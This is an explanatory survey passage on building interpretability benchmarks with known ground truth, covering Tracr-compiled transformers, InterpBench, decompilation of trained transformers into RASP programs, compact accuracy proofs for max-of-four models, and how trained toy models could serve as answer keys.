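*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformer weights, so researchers know both the algorithm a model uses and the parts that run it. Lindner and colleagues compare ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. Researchers can use compiled models to test tools, to study a single phenomenon in isolation, or to see how a transformer could carry out a given algorithm. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

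The main drawback is that compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that no two features share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream to make the models more realistic, but components that contain only zeros still contain only zeros afterward. A tool could find the right circuit in such a model just by discarding everything that is zero, which would not work in a trained model.

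In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled a large number of RASP programs into transformer weights and trained a neural network to recover each program from its weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. A decompiler's score therefore depends heavily on whether the ground truth is the exact program or only its input-output behavior. A program with the same outputs may still take different steps, although some of the mismatches could be trivial. The result gives no reason to expect that the network could decompile trained weights.

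### Training a model to have a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights. They used gradient descent to train new transformers to imitate the outputs and internal steps of compiled ones. Each head or feed-forward layer in the compiled model has a counterpart in the new one. The new models have up to four heads per layer, so some heads are spare and should do nothing.

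The training method uses activation patching. Let $H_V(b,s)$ be the compiled model's output on input $b$ when part $V$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. Let $L_{V'}(b,s)$ be the new model's output when the counterpart $V'$ undergoes the same swap. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, reduces the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_V(b,s),\; L_{V'}(b,s)\big).$$

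This loss does not stop the spare parts from interfering. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ with one part and has two spare parts. If the main part outputs $3x+2$ and the spare parts output $x$ and $-x$, the spare parts cancel and every swap of the main part gives the expected result. But for $x=1$, replacing the first spare part's output with its value for $x=4$ changes the answer from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which penalises any spare part $U$ whose swap moves the output away from the correct answer $y_b$:

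$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; L_U(b,s)\big).$$

A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every swap test on held-out inputs. In models trained without the second loss, some spare parts still affected the output. The full collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit that others had proposed for GPT-2.

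The ground truth in these models still has limits. The second loss keeps components outside the circuit from changing the output on the task's inputs, but they may behave differently on other inputs. Such a component can also add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. This may be why setting these components to zero sometimes changed the answer, while setting them to their average did not. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

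They give two kinds of evidence that the models are realistic. In an example task, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained model. They also ran a circuit-finding algorithm and ablated the parts it rejected. Compared with compiled models, their models showed changes in accuracy closer to those of ordinary models. But the designer chose the algorithm that each model implements, so ordinary training might have produced a different circuit.

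Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five circuit-finding tools, scoring each by how well it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removes connections one at a time and checks the effect on the output. It clearly beat subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, did not show which of the two was better. ACDC did about as well as one version of edge attribution patching, a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and much better than the basic version.

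The ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap test succeeded. They suggest that the small gradients are one reason two of the gradient-based tools did badly. They also argue that a tool that can't find the circuit in these tiny models won't give faithful results in large language models. That inference is weaker for a tool that fails because of unusually small gradients, since ordinary models may not have them.

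### Extracting a program from a trained transformer

A compiler turns a program into a transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, extracting programs from transformers trained in the usual way.

They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program without changing what it computes. Each token and each position becomes a variable. If $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the position itself, a first-layer head gives position $j$ the score

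$$(W_E t_i + W_P p_i)^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (W_E t_j + W_P p_j),$$

where $W_P$ is the table of positional encodings. Multiplied out, this is a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one line of the program. In later layers, every route by which a token could have arrived gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives 16,201,616.

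The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues train the constants for this replacement and check whether the model behaves as before.

Next, they prune the program. Every connection has a trainable gate, and a closed gate replaces whatever passed through it with a learned constant. Training the gates minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections}),$$

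where the first term measures how far the pruned model's predictions depart from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less faithful program. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they start by pruning connections between whole components, then separate routes, and finally single terms of the attention score.

Lastly, they try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward layers with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to positions whose token equals the current one". This worked for 34% of the attention operations and 19% of the feed-forward ones. For the rest, a person has to interpret a table of numbers or a set of sample inputs and outputs.

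Both models trained to find the most frequent character reduced to the same three-line program. It averages all the tokens, scores each character by its share and outputs the one with the highest score. Other extracted programs match mechanisms from earlier studies. A model that copies strings without repeated tokens uses an induction head. In a one-layer sorter, attention favours the smallest number above the current one, and the feed-forward layer then narrows the resulting mix to a single number. If no larger number is left, attention spreads out, and the feed-forward layer turns this pattern into the signal to stop.

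The program for brackets of one type with a maximum depth of 4 uses uniform attention. It computes the shares $o$, $c$ and $s$ of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. Because there is exactly one start token, $s$ serves as the unit of measurement:

- an opening bracket may follow if $o - c < 4s$;
- a closing bracket may follow if $o > c$;
- the string may end if $o = c$.

### How faithful the programs are, and where extraction fails

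Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model, at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. Successful extractions matched on 95% of inputs on average. Because the program is compared with the model rather than with the correct answer, it can in principle reproduce the model's mistakes. But a program that just meets the threshold fails to match the model on one input in ten, and those could be the rare inputs on which two mechanisms behave differently.

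They trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. In the main algorithmic comparison, extraction succeeded for all the models that generalised and no others. Among the formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 that the models generalised on, and for none of the other three.

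Huang and colleagues conclude that models that fail on longer inputs tend to use tangled mechanisms that no short program describes. However, they had required the programs to match the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens, where a failing model may behave erratically. To check whether this explained the failed extractions, they took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on much longer inputs, and required the programs to match only up to length 50. They could then extract programs from three of the six. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still reduced the match to almost zero, so erratic behaviour on long inputs explains only some of the failed extractions.

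A failed extraction doesn't show that a model has no simple mechanism. The method worked for brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. It failed for depth 3, even though that model was perfect at every length tested. The depth-3 model's layer normalisation could not be made linear without changing the model's behaviour.

If a benchmark used these programs as ground truth, nearly all its models would generalise well. A tool could do well on it and still fail on models like the single-stage sorters, which cannot handle long lists.

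### Do different seeds give the same program?

Huang and colleagues also trained models from ten seeds on each of eight algorithmic tasks. In the table, a graph shows which components remain connected after pruning, and so which parts of the network perform the task.

| Task | Seeds that generalised | Programs extracted | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
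| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit, three strings interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Models trained from ten seeds to find the most frequent character all learned the same program, but they implemented it with seven arrangements of parts. One ground-truth description of the algorithm could therefore cover all ten models, but a description of the parts would need seven versions. For copying without repeated pairs, the programs also differed between seeds.

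Some of these differences may come from the extraction method. Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 models several times, using different values of $\lambda$. Only 10 of the models gave the same program in every sufficiently faithful run.

The results across seeds also weaken the link between extraction and generalisation. The method extracted programs from two models that failed to generalise on the interleaved task, but not from three models that generalised on copying without repeated pairs. The agreement among the ten sorters is little evidence about the two kinds of two-layer sorter, because the ten had one layer and one head.

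### Proving a lower limit on accuracy

A mathematical proof can test an explanation of a model without a known correct explanation to compare it with. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head, no feed-forward layer and a width of 32.

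Gross and colleagues interpreted one model in detail. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number in the list is, and copies what it attends to. They then measured the same properties in models trained from 151 seeds. On average, the attention score rose by 1.24 for each step up in value, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one random list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

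There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can find a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof uses the explanation to check fewer cases. For example, because softmax forms weighted averages, the model must be right on the list 20, 30, 50, 10 if it is right on every list that ends in 10, contains 50 and has at most one other value, either 20 or 30. These simpler lists include 20, 20, 50, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. The proof only needs to check lists of this simpler kind to cover all the others.

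Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations. These proofs are valid only if they use the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out. Ordinary ablation uses typical values instead, so a proof is a much stricter test. The table gives the accuracy each proof could guarantee, with the standard deviation over the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
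|---|---|---|
| Try every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% ± 0.15 |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% ± 0.9 |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% ± 3.3 |
| Also reduce the QK circuit to its main direction | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% ± 3.5 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Each gives a true lower limit for any model with this design, whatever the seed. But the limit could drop to nearly zero if a new model worked differently from the explanation, so the small spread in the first rows is good evidence that the 151 models share a mechanism. If they all do, one can be 95% confident that at least 98% of seeds would ($0.05^{1/151} \approx 0.98$).

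The design probably explains part of that agreement, since a model with one head in one layer has few other ways to do the task. Besides their sorters, Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to output only the smallest number in a list, which is nearly the same task as outputting the largest. Only some of those models needed their second attention layer.

A low limit can also result from a weak proof. One proof strategy guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for models that are almost perfect. Small approximation errors add up if a proof has to assume the worst case for all of them. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice, which would make the approach hard to extend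 to deeper networks.

### When a trained model can serve as an answer key

Trained toy models are useful for testing interpretability tools because their weights come from ordinary training. Unlike compiled models, they contain the kinds of redundant heads, partial solutions and noise found in larger models. Anyone can check their outputs and train hundreds more. For some designs, the mechanism recurs so reliably that one explanation fits nearly every seed, as with the 151 models that find the largest number.

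One objection to using these models as ground truth is that researchers know their mechanisms only through interpretability methods. If the reference explanation came from ablation, a tool based on ablation has an advantage over one that reads the weights, even if both are equally good. The explanation may also be incomplete. Redwood Research studied its bracket checker for longer than most benchmark designers could, and causal scrubbing still exposed gaps in its explanation. And a toy model does only one thing, so a tool's success on it is weak evidence that the tool can find one mechanism among thousands.

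These objections rule out a key based on the task or on a single seed, but not one established separately for each checkpoint. For the two-layer sorters, a designer could remove the second attention layer from every model and also test every intact model on lists much longer than those in training. A model would enter the benchmark only if both results indicated the same solution. The long lists test the models out of distribution without ablation, which reduces the circularity. The benchmark would exclude borderline models, such as those that count as two-stage under one criterion but not another.

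The designer should also publish how many seeds learned each solution. With 26 two-stage and 74 single-stage models, a tool that always reports "first layer only" is right 74% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on the two groups lowers its score to 50%, the same as guessing. Alternatively, the designer could steer training by changing the initial weights of one layer, as Gatmiry and colleagues did, to produce equal numbers of both kinds. Some of the strongly steered sorters generalised less well, which suggests steered models may differ in other ways, so the benchmark should include unsteered models too.

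A benchmark should only ask questions that experiments have already answered. The removal test shows whether a sorter needs its second attention layer, but not how that layer finds the next number. In the histogram task, a benchmark can safely mark "inventory-based" as wrong for a counter with a single hidden neuron. A counter large enough to implement either counting strategy should have no label until someone has tested which one it uses.
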